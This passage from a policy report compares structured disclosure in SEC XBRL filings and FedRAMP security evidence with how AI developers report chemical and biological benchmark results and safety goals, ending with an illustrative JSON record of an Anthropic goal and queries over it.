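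Alder's executives must personally certify the company's annual and quarterly reports, but those certifications exclude the tagged data, according to SEC staff interpretations (2019). Alder must still include its tagging procedures when it evaluates its disclosure controls. If it finds a material error in the tags but none in the accounts, it must file a correction, but it doesn't have to warn investors to stop relying on the accounts. The SEC last updated the interpretations on September 25, 2026, and left these parts unchanged. In June, when SEC staff described what tagging costs companies, they discussed employees' time, software and outside tagging services, but not auditors' fees.

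Deloitte, one of the largest audit firms, asked the SEC in 2017 to work towards assurance over the tags. It suggested either a separate report on the tagged data or a wider definition of the financial controls that companies and auditors already assess (Lumb, 2017). Deloitte would earn fees from this work, but it reasonably argued that readers who find an audit opinion in the same Inline XBRL document as the tags could easily assume the opinion covers the tags.

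In the EU, by contrast, auditors check the tags. Companies listed on its regulated markets publish annual reports in the European Single Electronic Format, which also uses Inline XBRL. Under a 2020 European Commission interpretation, auditors give an opinion on whether the accounts comply with the format's rules, including those on tagging. They therefore have to compare tagged values with printed ones and judge whether the company picked the standard tag closest in meaning. Custom tags normally need a link to the nearest broader standard tag, and auditors check those links too. Such a link would help an American analyst looking for Birch Foods' "gross margin", because software could follow it back to a standard item.

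The ordinary audit, not the European opinion on tagging, covers whether Alder really made $400 million. The tagging opinion allows for immaterial errors, so a report could pass with a few wrong tags in its notes.

### Audit fees and delays

Auditors can use other companies' tagged accounts even if they never check their own client's tags. Alder's auditor could compare Alder's margins and stock levels with those of 50 other grocers in minutes and spend more time on whatever looks odd. Tagging may also push a company to tidy up its records before the audit.

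*The effect of mandatory XBRL and IFRS adoption on audit fees* (Shan and Troshani, 2016) examined 1,798 firm-years from companies on the Shanghai Stock Exchange between 2000 and 2011. XBRL lowered audit fees, but by less at larger companies. International accounting standards (IFRS) raised fees at companies of all sizes, again by less at larger ones. Both mandates applied to the companies in the sample, so much of the comparison is between earlier and later years, and other changes in the Chinese audit market could have affected the result.

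The American evidence is similar. The SEC reports that Amin, Eshleman and Feng found that audit fees and the wait for audit reports both fell after the mandate, probably in part because auditors became more efficient. The first companies had to start tagging in 2009, when many businesses were cutting costs, so a study of those years has to separate the effect of XBRL from the effect of pressure on auditors to charge less.

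Du and Wu compared American filings with and without XBRL and found that larger filers reported faster with it, but the smallest did not. They suggested that larger companies had updated their computer systems to handle tagging as part of their accounting. A small company that sends its finished accounts to an outside firm for tagging has added a step at the end.

Smaller companies gained more in the Shanghai study, but the two studies measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. A small company could save its auditor some work and still lose a few days to tagging. Alzeer, Ramakrishnan and Che Hashim's review of 155 articles, in *Reimagining Financial Reporting*, lists shorter audit delays among the benefits of XBRL and higher costs for smaller companies among its drawbacks.

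The SEC itself claims only that companies have benefited "in some instances", and it reports the direction of these effects but not their size. There is fairly good evidence that tagging didn't make audits slower or more expensive on average, but it is a much weaker basis for promising anyone savings.

### Wrong signs, wrong scales and missing tags

The early American filings contained some basic mistakes. Davies' *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data*, a law firm's summary of the SEC's proposal to change the format, lists positive numbers tagged as negative, figures in billions that should have been in millions, unnecessary custom tags, untagged numbers and missing calculations. Here is how some of these errors would look in Alder's accounts, and what a simple program could do about them:

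| Error | Alder prints | Software reads | Would an automatic check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | Cost of sales, $600 million | Minus $600 million | Yes, if the item can never be negative |
| Wrong scale | Gross profit, $400 million | $400 | Yes, because the sums no longer work |
| Missing tag | Crate deposits, $30 million | Nothing | Only if every company must report the item |
| Wrong tag | Rent, $25 million | Repairs, $25 million | Probably not |

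SEC staff blamed some of the errors on the original procedure, in which companies tagged a separate copy of the accounts. If Alder corrected a figure in its report at the last minute, it could forget to correct the copy. Inline XBRL removes that problem because companies tag the figures in the report itself.

The digits can still have the wrong scale. A post on a securities law site, *SEC Staff* (2025), quotes a reminder from the SEC's economists about "public float", the value of a company's publicly held shares. One company had reported a float of $78 million in its text and $78 in its data. This mistake is easy to make in Inline XBRL because the page still looks correct if the filer leaves out the setting that adds six zeros. Public float appears on the cover of the report and isn't part of any sum, so the arithmetic checks that protect gross profit can't catch the error. Comparing the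 figure with the previous year's would catch it.

Missing data seems to be at least as common. In XBRL International's *Data-quality corner*, a series on letters from the SEC to individual companies, failing to tag all or part of the accounts is among the most frequent faults. Those letters aren't a random sample, though, because SEC staff can see immediately that a file is missing but may never notice rent tagged as repairs. According to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Issues Sample Comment Letter Regarding XBRL Disclosures*, the SEC's 2023 sample letter also covers companies whose tagged share count on the cover differs materially from the count elsewhere in the filing.

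Some gaps in the data come from the rules rather than from mistakes. Williams tried to extract 70 accounting items from American filings to predict companies' future earnings, but too many were missing. One reason was that the tagged data had to match the printed accounts exactly. Suppose Alder prints $125 million of current liabilities and $75 million of long-term debt but no total. A query for total liabilities returns nothing, even though a reader could easily add the two figures and Alder has followed the SEC's rules. Williams was able to build the prediction models after calculating the missing items by hand from other tagged figures, and argued that the taxonomy could do those sums automatically at no extra cost to companies. Designers of a format for safety goals would likewise have to choose between recording only what a developer wrote and filling in what follows from it.

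### Whether the errors declined

The SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018), which adopted the new format, noted that some observers had reported improvements in XBRL data since the mandate began. That is plausible, because companies and their filing agents had years of practice by then. But in their 2025 reminder, the economists wrote that staff had "continued" to find scaling errors, so practice hasn't eliminated even the simplest ones.

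Automatic checks helped where the correct answer can be calculated, and filing fees are the best example. A company selling shares pays the SEC a fee based on their value, and a rule adopted in 2021 requires it to tag the figures used to calculate the fee. If the rate were $140 per million dollars, a company offering $10 million of shares would owe $1,400, and the filing system could compare that with the amount the company entered. Companies can now correct mistakes before filing, and SEC staff no longer have to do every calculation by hand.

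The SEC can also refuse a file. For instance, it may suspend a filing if the tagged company name differs too much from the name in its system. Federal agencies faced no such consequence when they ignored their duty to publish plans as data.

Legal liability probably also mattered. In the first years, Rule 406T gave companies less liability for tagged data than for the rest of a filing, as long as they promptly corrected any errors they found. Since the rule expired in October 2014, a misleading tag has carried the same legal risk as a misleading number on the page.

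This should make companies more careful, but the protection ended while software was improving and filers were gaining experience, so the effect of ending it is hard to measure separately. Companies don't seem to have switched to custom tags to avoid the risk, since the share of these tags was slightly lower ten years later. They also couldn't go back to plain text, because tagging was compulsory, whereas an AI developer that publishes data voluntarily could.

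The SEC's inspector general is examining whether the office that runs the filing system does enough to promote reliable submissions. XBRL US (2026) reports that the evaluation covers October 2023 to May 2025 and that its report is due in fiscal year 2027.

### Who gained from faster reading

The hope was that cheap data would help investors who couldn't afford expensive databases. Compustat took an average of 14 weekdays to add a new filing, according to research that Williams cites, and it left out many smaller companies. A tagged filing is free and available to everyone at once.

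In the first year, the results seemed to show the opposite. Blankespoor, Miller and White found wider bid-ask spreads around the annual reports of companies that had started using XBRL. The bid-ask spread is the difference between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. Dealers widen it to protect themselves when they fear trading with better-informed people. If investors can normally buy Alder's shares at $50.05 and sell them at $49.95, a dealer might change those prices to $50.10 and $49.90 when it suspects that some traders have understood a new filing faster than everyone else.

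A likely explanation is that large investors had software to read the tags before small ones did. The first companies to adopt XBRL were the largest. Dozens of analysts already followed many of them, so ordinary investors had little to gain from another source of data.

Later studies were more favourable. Kim, Li and Liu found that XBRL reduced the disadvantage of individual investors and foreign institutions relative to domestic institutions. Other research cited by the SEC found that company insiders lost some of their advantage over outsiders, as did local investors over distant ones. The SEC also cites evidence that share prices came to reflect more company-specific information and that companies raised money more cheaply.

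Both sets of results could be right, because free tools and commercial services needed time to appear. Small investors may also have benefited indirectly, through journalists and analysts who used the data. The SEC's summary doesn't give the sizes of these effects either, so a small investor can't tell from it whether the improvement was worth cents or hundreds of dollars. Alzeer and colleagues found that results on the accuracy of analysts' forecasts varied across studies.

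People do use the data. FASB's staff have completed more than 200 research projects with XBRL data. Between August 2022 and February 2026, people and programs downloaded the SEC's datasets on large investors' shareholdings about 2.7 million times, though those files use XML rather than XBRL, and a program that downloads the same file every day is counted each time. Even with those caveats, the situation is very different from StratML's.

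Language models now read company accounts too. The SEC cites a 2025 study by Farr and colleagues that tested AI on financial data in several formats. Giving the model XBRL almost eliminated errors of scale, such as confusing thousands with millions. That is a strong argument for tagging accounts even when AI can read the printed version, but only if the tags are right. A model given the tagged public float of $78 would repeat the error, when it might have got the correct figure of $78 million from the page.

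### How companies changed what they report

Making company reports easier to compare can change what a company discloses. Suppose Alder says in its notes that "a number of" its stores have leases ending within two years. Comparing Alder with other grocers would mean reading every grocer's notes, so few investors ask for the exact share. Once software can extract the figure, a table of grocers might show 14 percent for Birch and a blank for Alder. Investors may then suspect that Alder's figure is bad, which gives Alder a reason to publish it if it is good.

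Blankespoor tested this idea in a later study, which the SEC cites as evidence that closer monitoring led companies to disclose more numbers. The result is relevant to safety reporting because it suggests that a format can affect how much companies disclose, as well as how easily people find it. If several developers reported the length of their external safety tests in the same field, others would find it harder to justify leaving that field blank.

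Companies also have reasons to disclose less. A rival grocer can also read Alder's lease figures and use them to bid for its best sites. Each extra number adds work, because American companies must separately tag almost every amount in their footnotes. The staff interpretations list exceptions, including an altitude of 27,000 feet and the "1%" in "1% fat milk". The accountants interviewed in Italy saw no increase in disclosure, but Blankespoor's study suggests that in the US the pressure to disclose more was, on average, stronger than the reasons to disclose less.

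A company can publish more numbers without being more informative. Alder could publish the exact age of its delivery vans and stay vague about its leases, so a regulator would want to know which numbers companies added before calling the change an improvement.

Kim, Kim and Lim studied earnings management, in which managers make profits look better or smoother by using the judgement that accounting rules allow them. Alder, for example, has to estimate how much of its stock will spoil. If it expects to lose $20 million but records only $12 million, this year's profit rises by $8 million and a later year's profit falls by the same amount. Anyone who can quickly compare Alder's estimate with those of other grocers may notice that it is suspiciously low.

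The researchers found that XBRL constrained this behaviour among the American companies that had to adopt it. The SEC attributes the change to closer monitoring by investors and others. The study is among the best evidence that structured data can affect conduct, but it measured accounting estimates, and managers can reach a profit target in other ways. Alder, for example, could delay repairs to its freezers until January and report the saving truthfully. Better data on estimates might even encourage this, just as hospital targets encouraged neglect of whatever they didn't measure.

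### How the SEC chooses what to examine

The SEC was one of the main beneficiaries of its own rule. Its staff use three internal programs to search the data. Filer Profile shows a company's main figures and highlights those that may indicate high risk. Another compares companies and tracks changes in footnote text from one period to the next. The third, iView, picks out custom tags and displays figures over time.

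A reviewer might use these programs to find every grocer whose estimate of spoiled stock fell while its total stock grew, and then read those few reports in full. The reviewer can use the data to decide where to start and what to ask, but not to determine whether Alder cheated, since Alder may have bought better refrigerators. The SEC has sent some companies comment letters after reviewing their tagged accounts. Its staff who oversee investment funds pass suspicious findings to the divisions that inspect firms and bring cases.

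The SEC says tagged data has made some violations much easier to find and pursue, and its report gives two examples. Staff used the data in an investigation connected to an action brought in 2023, and in an investigation of cybersecurity disclosures that led to charges against four companies in October 2024. The report doesn't say that the data prompted either investigation. Two examples are few for a system that has operated since 2009, though others may be confidential or hard to trace to one source of evidence.

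The report also does not explain exactly what makes Filer Profile mark a figure as risky. There is good reason to keep that private, because if companies knew that a five-point rise in profit margin triggered a review, some would report a rise just below that. A regulator of AI developers could publish the format of its records but not its rules for choosing which ones to inspect.

### Where the American rules stand

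Tagging is now a normal part of US company reporting. Of the 55 forms and schedules that the SEC's June 2026 report covers, 43 require at least some machine-readable data. But the SEC adopted no new tagging requirements for these forms and schedules between its December 2025 and June 2026 reports, and several recent steps would reduce or delay structured filing.

A rule from December 2024 required firms that run and serve the markets to use Inline XBRL in parts of several forms (XBRL US, 2024). In September 2025 the SEC postponed some of the rule's deadlines by twelve months (SEC, 2025). A year later it exempted filers from certain Inline XBRL requirements, according to Newsroom America.

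The SEC has also proposed letting listed companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, which would halve the number of regular tagged accounts from each company that switched. By August 8, 2026, opponents had written 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original comment letters, according to a count by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. People who write such letters usually feel strongly, so the count doesn't show what investors in general think. The SEC's separate proposal on executives' pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would simplify the pay tables and amend the main tagging rule.

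Some small companies could stop tagging their filings. In May the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposed two main categories of company, large accelerated filers and everyone else. The proposal wouldn't itself end anyone's tagging, but XBRL US (2026) points out that the SEC is asking in it whether companies with assets of $35 million or less should be exempt from some or all tagging.

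The cost of tagging is modest for most companies. A 2018 survey of 1,032 smaller companies found a median of $2,500 a year for those that outsourced everything, and costs for small companies had fallen by 45 percent between 2014 and 2017. A survey of 139 mostly Nasdaq-listed companies found a median of $7,500 for each quarterly report, perhaps because many of them were larger and had more to tag. Both surveys predate Inline XBRL. More recently, the SEC estimated that tagging takes 53 hours of a company's own time per filing, while XBRL US, which promotes the standard, got an average of 22 hours from a survey of 26 companies. The SEC kept its figure because such a small sample may not be representative.

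An expense of $2,500 is trivial for a company with $35 million in assets but noticeable for one with $300,000. But commercial databases often omit the smallest companies, so their tagged filings may be the only cheap source of data on them. These companies have also produced some of the worst custom tags. I would try free tagging software and stricter checks before an exemption, since the SEC already gives companies a fillable form that tags their filing fees without requiring them to know XBRL.

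The SEC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2024) moves towards more structure by setting common standards for data collected by nine federal financial agencies. It took effect on October 1, 2026. The agencies' proposal included shared identifiers for companies, financial products, places and dates, so that a bank regulator and the SEC could recognise the same company in their records. The rule doesn't change anyone's reporting yet, because each agency must first decide which of its forms will use the standards.

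## Machine-readable evidence in security certification and AI model testing

In company accounts, a person usually decides what to report and which tag to attach. Security evidence can instead come from a program that inspects a computer system directly and records what it finds. The US government spent about ten years trying to collect such evidence from its cloud suppliers as structured data, and began requiring it in 2026. Researchers have also proposed standard ways to report AI test results. These results are closer than security evidence to what developers put in their system cards, but they are harder to interpret.

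### One control, from catalogue to open fix

FedRAMP certifies cloud services for use by US federal agencies. Suppliers must show that they follow a long list of security controls from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST worked with FedRAMP to develop the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a family of linked file formats for the documents this process produces.

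One control in the catalogue, IA-2(1), requires multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts, so an administrator needs something besides a password, such as a physical security key. Suppose a fictional supplier, Larch Cloud, has 40 administrators:

| Document | What it contains | Entry for IA-2(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Control catalogue | Every control, with an identifier | Use multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts |
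| Baseline | The controls a given level of certification requires | Included |
| System security plan | How the supplier implements each control | Administrators log in with a security key |
| Assessment results | What an assessor tested and found | 37 of 40 accounts use a key, so the control is not satisfied |
| Plan of action and milestones | Weaknesses still open, with dates for fixing them | Keys for the other three accounts by March 31 |

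In OSCAL, these documents refer to each other by identifier. Here are simplified fragments of the last two:

```json
"findings": [{
  "uuid": "finding-17",
  "target": {
    "target-id": "ia-2.1_obj",
    "status": { "state": "not-satisfied" }
  }
}]

"poam-items": [{
  "title": "Security keys for three administrators",
  "related-findings": [{ "finding-uuid": "finding-17" }]
}]
```

The second fragment points to the finding it is meant to fix. A program can therefore list every failed control that has no planned fix, and an agency with 50 suppliers can check which of them have failed IA-2(1) without anyone having to open 50 plans in Word.

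### Why suppliers didn't use OSCAL

According to the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), NIST released OSCAL 1.0.0 in 2021 and FedRAMP received its first OSCAL submissions in 2022. The foundation lists a "fresh start" for OSCAL at FedRAMP in 2024 and a "shut down" in 2025. In September 2025, FedRAMP (2025) admitted that years of promises about automation had not been fulfilled.

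During 2025, FedRAMP handled more than 100 authorizations under its traditional Rev5 process without receiving any OSCAL files. Suppliers could have started from the baselines FedRAMP had published in OSCAL, but FedRAMP also accepted Word and Excel files, and suppliers gained little by sending anything else.

Suppliers were willing to produce structured data in formats other than OSCAL. The first pilot of FedRAMP's new 20x process required machine-readable material and drew 26 complete packages in under three months, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. None of the formal participants used OSCAL to structure the material.

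A better format also wouldn't have changed what suppliers wrote. In 1990, NIST reviewed agencies' security plans and wondered whether they were "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP quotes this warning and says suppliers still write narratives that have no direct tie to the system they describe. Larch could write "administrators log in with a security key" in a valid OSCAL file while three of its administrators use only a password.

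### The deadlines

OMB told agencies in July 2024 to make their own compliance tools able to read and write OSCAL or a successor format within two years. FedRAMP's deadlines for suppliers came later and changed twice in 2026. These are the ones for Rev5, where Class D is the certification for the most sensitive uses:

| | January proposal | March revision | Final rules, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applicants | Fully machine-readable from September 30, 2026 | Class D fully machine-readable from May 1, 2027, others semi-structured text from January 1 | JSON security record from January 1, 2027 |
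| Certified services | At the next annual assessment after September 30, 2026 | Around the next annual assessment, with a November 1, 2027 milestone | From August 1, 2027, with grace until the next independent assessment begins |
| Format | OSCAL, or a public format that at least five suppliers maintain | To be specified in June | FedRAMP's JSON schemas, with OSCAL optional in some cases |

Under the January proposal, a supplier that still hadn't complied by September 30, 2027 would have lost its certification. FedRAMP argued that suppliers had to move first to break a "chicken or the egg" problem, much like the one that held back StratML. Most public comments expressed deep concerns, and nearly all commenters wanted more time, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026). FedRAMP also refused to build software for suppliers, because that would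 require at least three to five times its budget.

The final rules are broader than the March plan but require a simpler file. Under FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026), suppliers in Classes B to D must briefly explain how they meet each control and report its implementation status and the results of independent checks. They must provide this information in both JSON and a human-readable form. FedRAMP (2026) requires only two top-level fields, a link to an overview of the service and the list of responses to FedRAMP's rules. Suppliers may add their own structure. This flexibility should make adoption easier, but it could reproduce the problem of custom tags in company accounts.

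In Larch's chain, FedRAMP has also replaced the system security plan with the new record and an overview, and the plan of action and milestones with a list of accepted weaknesses. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says the second change was made because suppliers mostly used those plans to accept weaknesses for long periods anyway. The new label is more accurate, but Larch would no longer be promising to fix its three accounts by March.

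These rules name a format and are enforced by a body that can refuse certification, whereas the federal duty to publish agency plans as data has neither feature. FedRAMP put a free schema validator on its website in July. But it will stop accepting new applicants under the Rev5 rules on June 11, 2027, and it wants everyone to move to 20x.

### Evidence that refreshes itself

Under 20x, suppliers report on Key Security Indicators, each of which describes a security outcome such as "adopting passwordless methods". Suppliers are supposed to demonstrate these outcomes with measurements rather than written descriptions. FedRAMP prefers what it calls deterministic telemetry, meaning reproducible data collected directly from the system. Text from a generative AI model doesn't count, even if it is accurate.

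FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated checks for each indicator in Class C and four in Class D, but only recommends one in Class B. If Larch applied for Class C, one script might read the login settings of all 40 administrators every night, and another might try to log in without a key. Larch would have to provide daily results for up to a year, where it has them. The package it submits must show the state of the service within the previous seven days.

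Suppliers also file a quarterly report. It includes accepted vulnerabilities and either a list of incidents or an attestation that there were none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The attestation is useful because a blank field would be ambiguous.

Someone still has to review the automated checks. Larch's nightly script will miss an administrator account on a server that isn't in the company's inventory, just as comparing two databases in Phoenix couldn't find veterans who were missing from both. FedRAMP therefore asks for "verification" that a measure suits its indicator and "validation" that it works as intended. GAO nearly reverses the two terms when it discusses performance data, so a shared database of both would need to define them.

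Schellman, a firm that assesses suppliers, says its assessors now review scripts and code live instead of requesting evidence in advance. Most suppliers are only "partially automated", so the assessors write a detailed narrative about which parts are automated and whether the results are accurate. Assessors now write some of the prose that suppliers used to write, which is probably an improvement, since assessors have less reason to make the system look good.

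Uptake is small but growing. In early November 2026, the AI search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full Class C certification under 20x (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). 20x also had seven certifications in Class A, the new entry level, but none yet in B or D. About 26 other products held certifications from the pilots, and nearly 100 had begun the process. By comparison, more than 500 services are certified under Rev5.

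It is less clear who reads the evidence. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but that it lacks the data to show this properly. Even those figures would not show whether any agency has queried the evidence behind the products.

Several frontier developers are already taking part. ChatGPT has a pilot Class C certification, Google's Gemini for Government has one in Class B, and Anthropic has a product in the process. These companies can evidently produce structured evidence when a large customer requires it. But the evidence covers the security of a cloud service, not whether the model inside it could help someone build a weapon.

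### What a test score needs beside it

Developers report that kind of danger mainly through test results in system cards. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, and developers run several on biology and chemistry before a release. The score alone says little:

| Field | Why the score depends on it |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | A version trained to refuse may score low on tasks it could do |
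| Questions and prompts | Picking one right answer is easier than finding all of them |
| Tools | A model may solve a task with web search or code that it would fail without them |
| Effort | More attempts, more time and better prompting usually raise the score |
| Grading | A lenient grader, human or AI, produces a higher score |
| Baseline | 40 percent is alarming if experts get 20 and reassuring if they get 90 |
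| Uncertainty | A small difference on a short test may be luck |

Testing effort, such as the number of attempts a model is allowed, can greatly change a result. If a model solves a task on 20 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Two developers could therefore accurately report 20 percent and 89 percent for the same model.

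Uncertainty matters most on short tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Suppose a model answers 20 correctly, or 61 percent. The standard error is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 33), about 8.5 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 44 to 77 percent. If the next model answers 24 correctly, the 12-point increase could easily be due to chance.

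*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns requirements like these into a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the test works, how testers got the best performance out of the model, the scores, the baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

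STREAM also addresses a common objection to detailed reporting, the need for secrecy. If publishing a detail could help an attacker, the developer can omit it, show it to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the card. Readers then know that the detail exists and that the independent body has seen it.

STREAM is a checklist with a three-page template for people who write and read reports, not a file format. The EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who work on AI evaluation, released a file format called Every Eval Ever in 2026. Its JSON schema has fields for the model, the settings used to generate answers, the metric, the score and the source of the result, including whether the developer or a third party ran the test. It also records whether a lower score is better, which the StratML fragment about homeless veterans left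 out.

With a common format, results from many sources can go in one database, but settings that nobody published will still be missing. If a volunteer copies a score from a system card that doesn't mention whether the model had tools, the record will lack that information too. Software can at least exclude that record from a comparison, while a reader looking at two bar charts may not notice the omission.

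### The same model at 59 and 44 percent

The Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures, provides a clear example of how settings change a result. OpenAI's system card for o3 reported a score of 59 percent, the same as for the earlier o1. A reader would conclude that o3 was no more capable in virology.

OpenAI had used a version of SecureBio's test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version may have been saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between good models.

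I'm not sure saturation is the whole explanation, since 59 percent is a strange maximum score for a test. OpenAI also used an early edition with slightly different questions, which might account for some of the difference. It did say which answer format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out. But OpenAI didn't explain to readers of the card how the format might affect the comparison.

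Baselines can mislead in the same way. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, which makes the results look much more serious. For virology, though, they could not find scores from the same version of the test. They note that the experts took the harder version and Gemini the easier one.

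### How complete the system cards are

Reed and colleagues scored three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM, choosing ones that were among the most detailed at the time. Two of them independently scored most of the tests, all three settled disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. These are the numbers of applicable criteria that each card met at least partly:

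| System card | Test | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more cards, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. Reed and colleagues see this as an easy opportunity for improvement, since each company could copy what another already does. For example, Gemini's card gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human baseline, while the other two gave the baseline but no intervals. These combined totals are probably a little generous, like SaferAI's "peer ceiling" for safety frameworks.

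None of the cards met the other seven criteria. They included no example questions, no full account of how testers had prompted and equipped the model, and no concrete result that would have proved their conclusions wrong. Companies have a reason to hide questions, because a published question can end up in the next model's training data, but publishing one example out of 33 would carry little of that risk.

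The scorers all helped write STREAM, so they graded the cards against their own idea of good reporting. The cards came out before the standard, so the results show how much was missing in spring 2025, not whether companies ignored STREAM or have improved since.

A complete card could still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the conclusions developers draw from them.

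### From a score to a claim of safety

A program can look up whether a system meets IA-2(1). Larch has a list of administrators, and the control is satisfied when all of them need a second factor to log in, so the test checks almost exactly what the control requires.

Suppose Norland AI, the fictional developer from earlier, claims that its new model can't give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. No script can check every novice and every request, but Norland can run a benchmark on which the model scores 30 percent and experts score 50. To support its claim with that result, Norland has to argue that its testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, that the questions cover the difficult parts of making a weapon, and that someone who can't get expert answers from the model won't get dangerous help in another way. If any of these arguments fails, the claim can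 be false even if the score is correct.

Some of this argument can go in machine-readable fields. STREAM asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Norland could record in advance that any score below the expert baseline rules it out. Software could then confirm that the model's score of 30 is below the baseline of 50, and that Norland hadn't moved the threshold after seeing the result. A biologist would have to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

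The contrast is only partial. A cloud service can pass every control and still get hacked, and FedRAMP says its certification doesn't mean the whole government has accepted the risk, because each agency has to decide that for itself. Some AI safeguards also resemble security controls. Norland could check every night that everyone with access to its model's weights uses a security key, and that its biological weapons classifier is screening all the traffic it should. But Norland would still need people to try to get past the classifier to find out whether it stops a determined expert.

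## One safety goal written as a structured record

The first phase of Anthropic's "moonshot" security project is a good goal to write as a structured record because its short history includes a postponement, a typo and a partial result. The record below is an illustration created for this report from Anthropic's public archive and change log. Anthropic has neither published nor approved it.

```json
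{
  "id": "anthropic/moonshot-security/phase-1",
  "text": "an inventory of needed components and preliminary analysis of costs and timelines",
  "binding": false,
  "owner": "not published",
  "date_set": "2026-04-02",
  "target_date": "2026-09-30",
  "indicator": "inventory and analysis finished",
  "stated_confidence": "not published",
  "parts": [
    { "part": "inventory", "from": "goal", "result": "done" },
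    { "part": "costs", "from": "goal", "result": "partly reported" },
    { "part": "timelines", "from": "goal", "result": "unclear" },
    { "part": "physical security", "from": "project description",
      "result": "not a focus" }
  ],
  "revisions": [
    { "date": "2026-05-05", "type": "change", "field": "target_date",
      "old": "2026-05-15", "new": "2026-09-30",
      "reason": "resources moved to a broader security goal" },
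    { "date": "2026-07-29", "type": "correction", "field": "target_date",
      "old": "2026-09-15", "new": "2026-09-30",
      "reason": "typo on the page" }
  ],
  "status": { "value": "completed", "as_of": "2026-09-30",
              "announced": "2026-10-19" },
  "evidence": "not published",
  "redacted": "unknown",
  "graded_by": "Anthropic"
}
```

"Not published" means that Anthropic's public pages give no value. In February Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would launch some moonshot projects, but it didn't state a confidence level when it set the Phase 1 deadline in April. It doesn't name an owner for the goal, and in its October update it doesn't cite a document showing what the inventory contains. There is better evidence for the other moonshot project, since Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a post on progress in provable inference, the method for signing a model's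 outputs. The redaction field is "unknown" because Anthropic says that it has redacted the roadmap but not which goals the redactions affect.

Some entries needed judgement. Anthropic set no separate measure for Phase 1, so the indicator is whether the inventory and analysis are finished. Anthropic reported exploring the systems with the longest lead times, which may or may not amount to an analysis of timelines. Physical security appears in the project description but not in the goal, so the record lists it with its source, and readers who think it doesn't count can filter it out. If Anthropic wrote the record itself, it would have to make and defend these choices.

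### Four queries

If each moonshot project counts separately, Anthropic has published 12 goals, of which seven are closed and five open. Suppose all 12 have records in this format. A query for postponed goals might look like this:

```sql
SELECT goal_id, new_date - old_date AS days
FROM revisions
WHERE field = 'target_date' AND type = 'change';
```

Here are the answers to that query and three others, sorted by the sense of "verifiable" that each one bears on:

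| Question | Answer | Sense of "verifiable" |
|---|---|---|
| Which goals moved, and by how long? | Phase 1, from May 15 to September 30, or 138 days | Nobody has silently changed it |
| Which did Anthropic retire after their target date? | Upholding Claude's Constitution, 18 days after | The statement exists |
| Which "achieved" goals left out a stated part? | Phase 1 (physical security) and red-teaming (chemical weapons) | It agrees with the publisher's other statements |
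| Which results have an outside grader? | None of the seven | It is true (still unchecked) |

The first answer depends on keeping corrections separate from changes. If a program had copied the mistaken September 15 deadline and treated its correction as a change, the query would have returned two postponements, of 123 and 15 days. The query misses Anthropic's July change to the 90-day rule for its Constitution, because that change didn't move the target date. A search for changed text would find it, but a person would have to work out that the new wording allows more time.

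For the 18 days before Anthropic retired the Constitution goal, readers could see that the October 1 target date had passed but not whether the company had met the goal. Software could have flagged the missing result as overdue on October 2. The query has to distinguish retiring a goal from removing a completed one from the page. For example, Anthropic finished the data-retention report on time and removed that goal 34 days after its target date.

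The third query compares what Anthropic promised with what it later reported. The results omit the Constitution goal, which also fell short in part, because the query selects achieved goals and Anthropic had labelled this one "retired".

If the last query returns nothing, readers have only Anthropic's word for the seven results, which may still all be true.

None of the four queries compares Anthropic with another developer. A comparison would require other developers to publish dated goals too, and to use the same tags for similar goals.

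### Testing the record against gaming

A company could still use this format in many ways to look safer without being safer. Required fields would prevent some of these tricks, as would a locked history, which stores every version so that the company can't alter it. Only an outside examiner with access to the company could detect others.

| Tactic | Required field | Locked history | Outside examiner |
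|---|---|---|---|
| Vague indicator | Catches a blank or a missing number | No help | Needed for vague wording |
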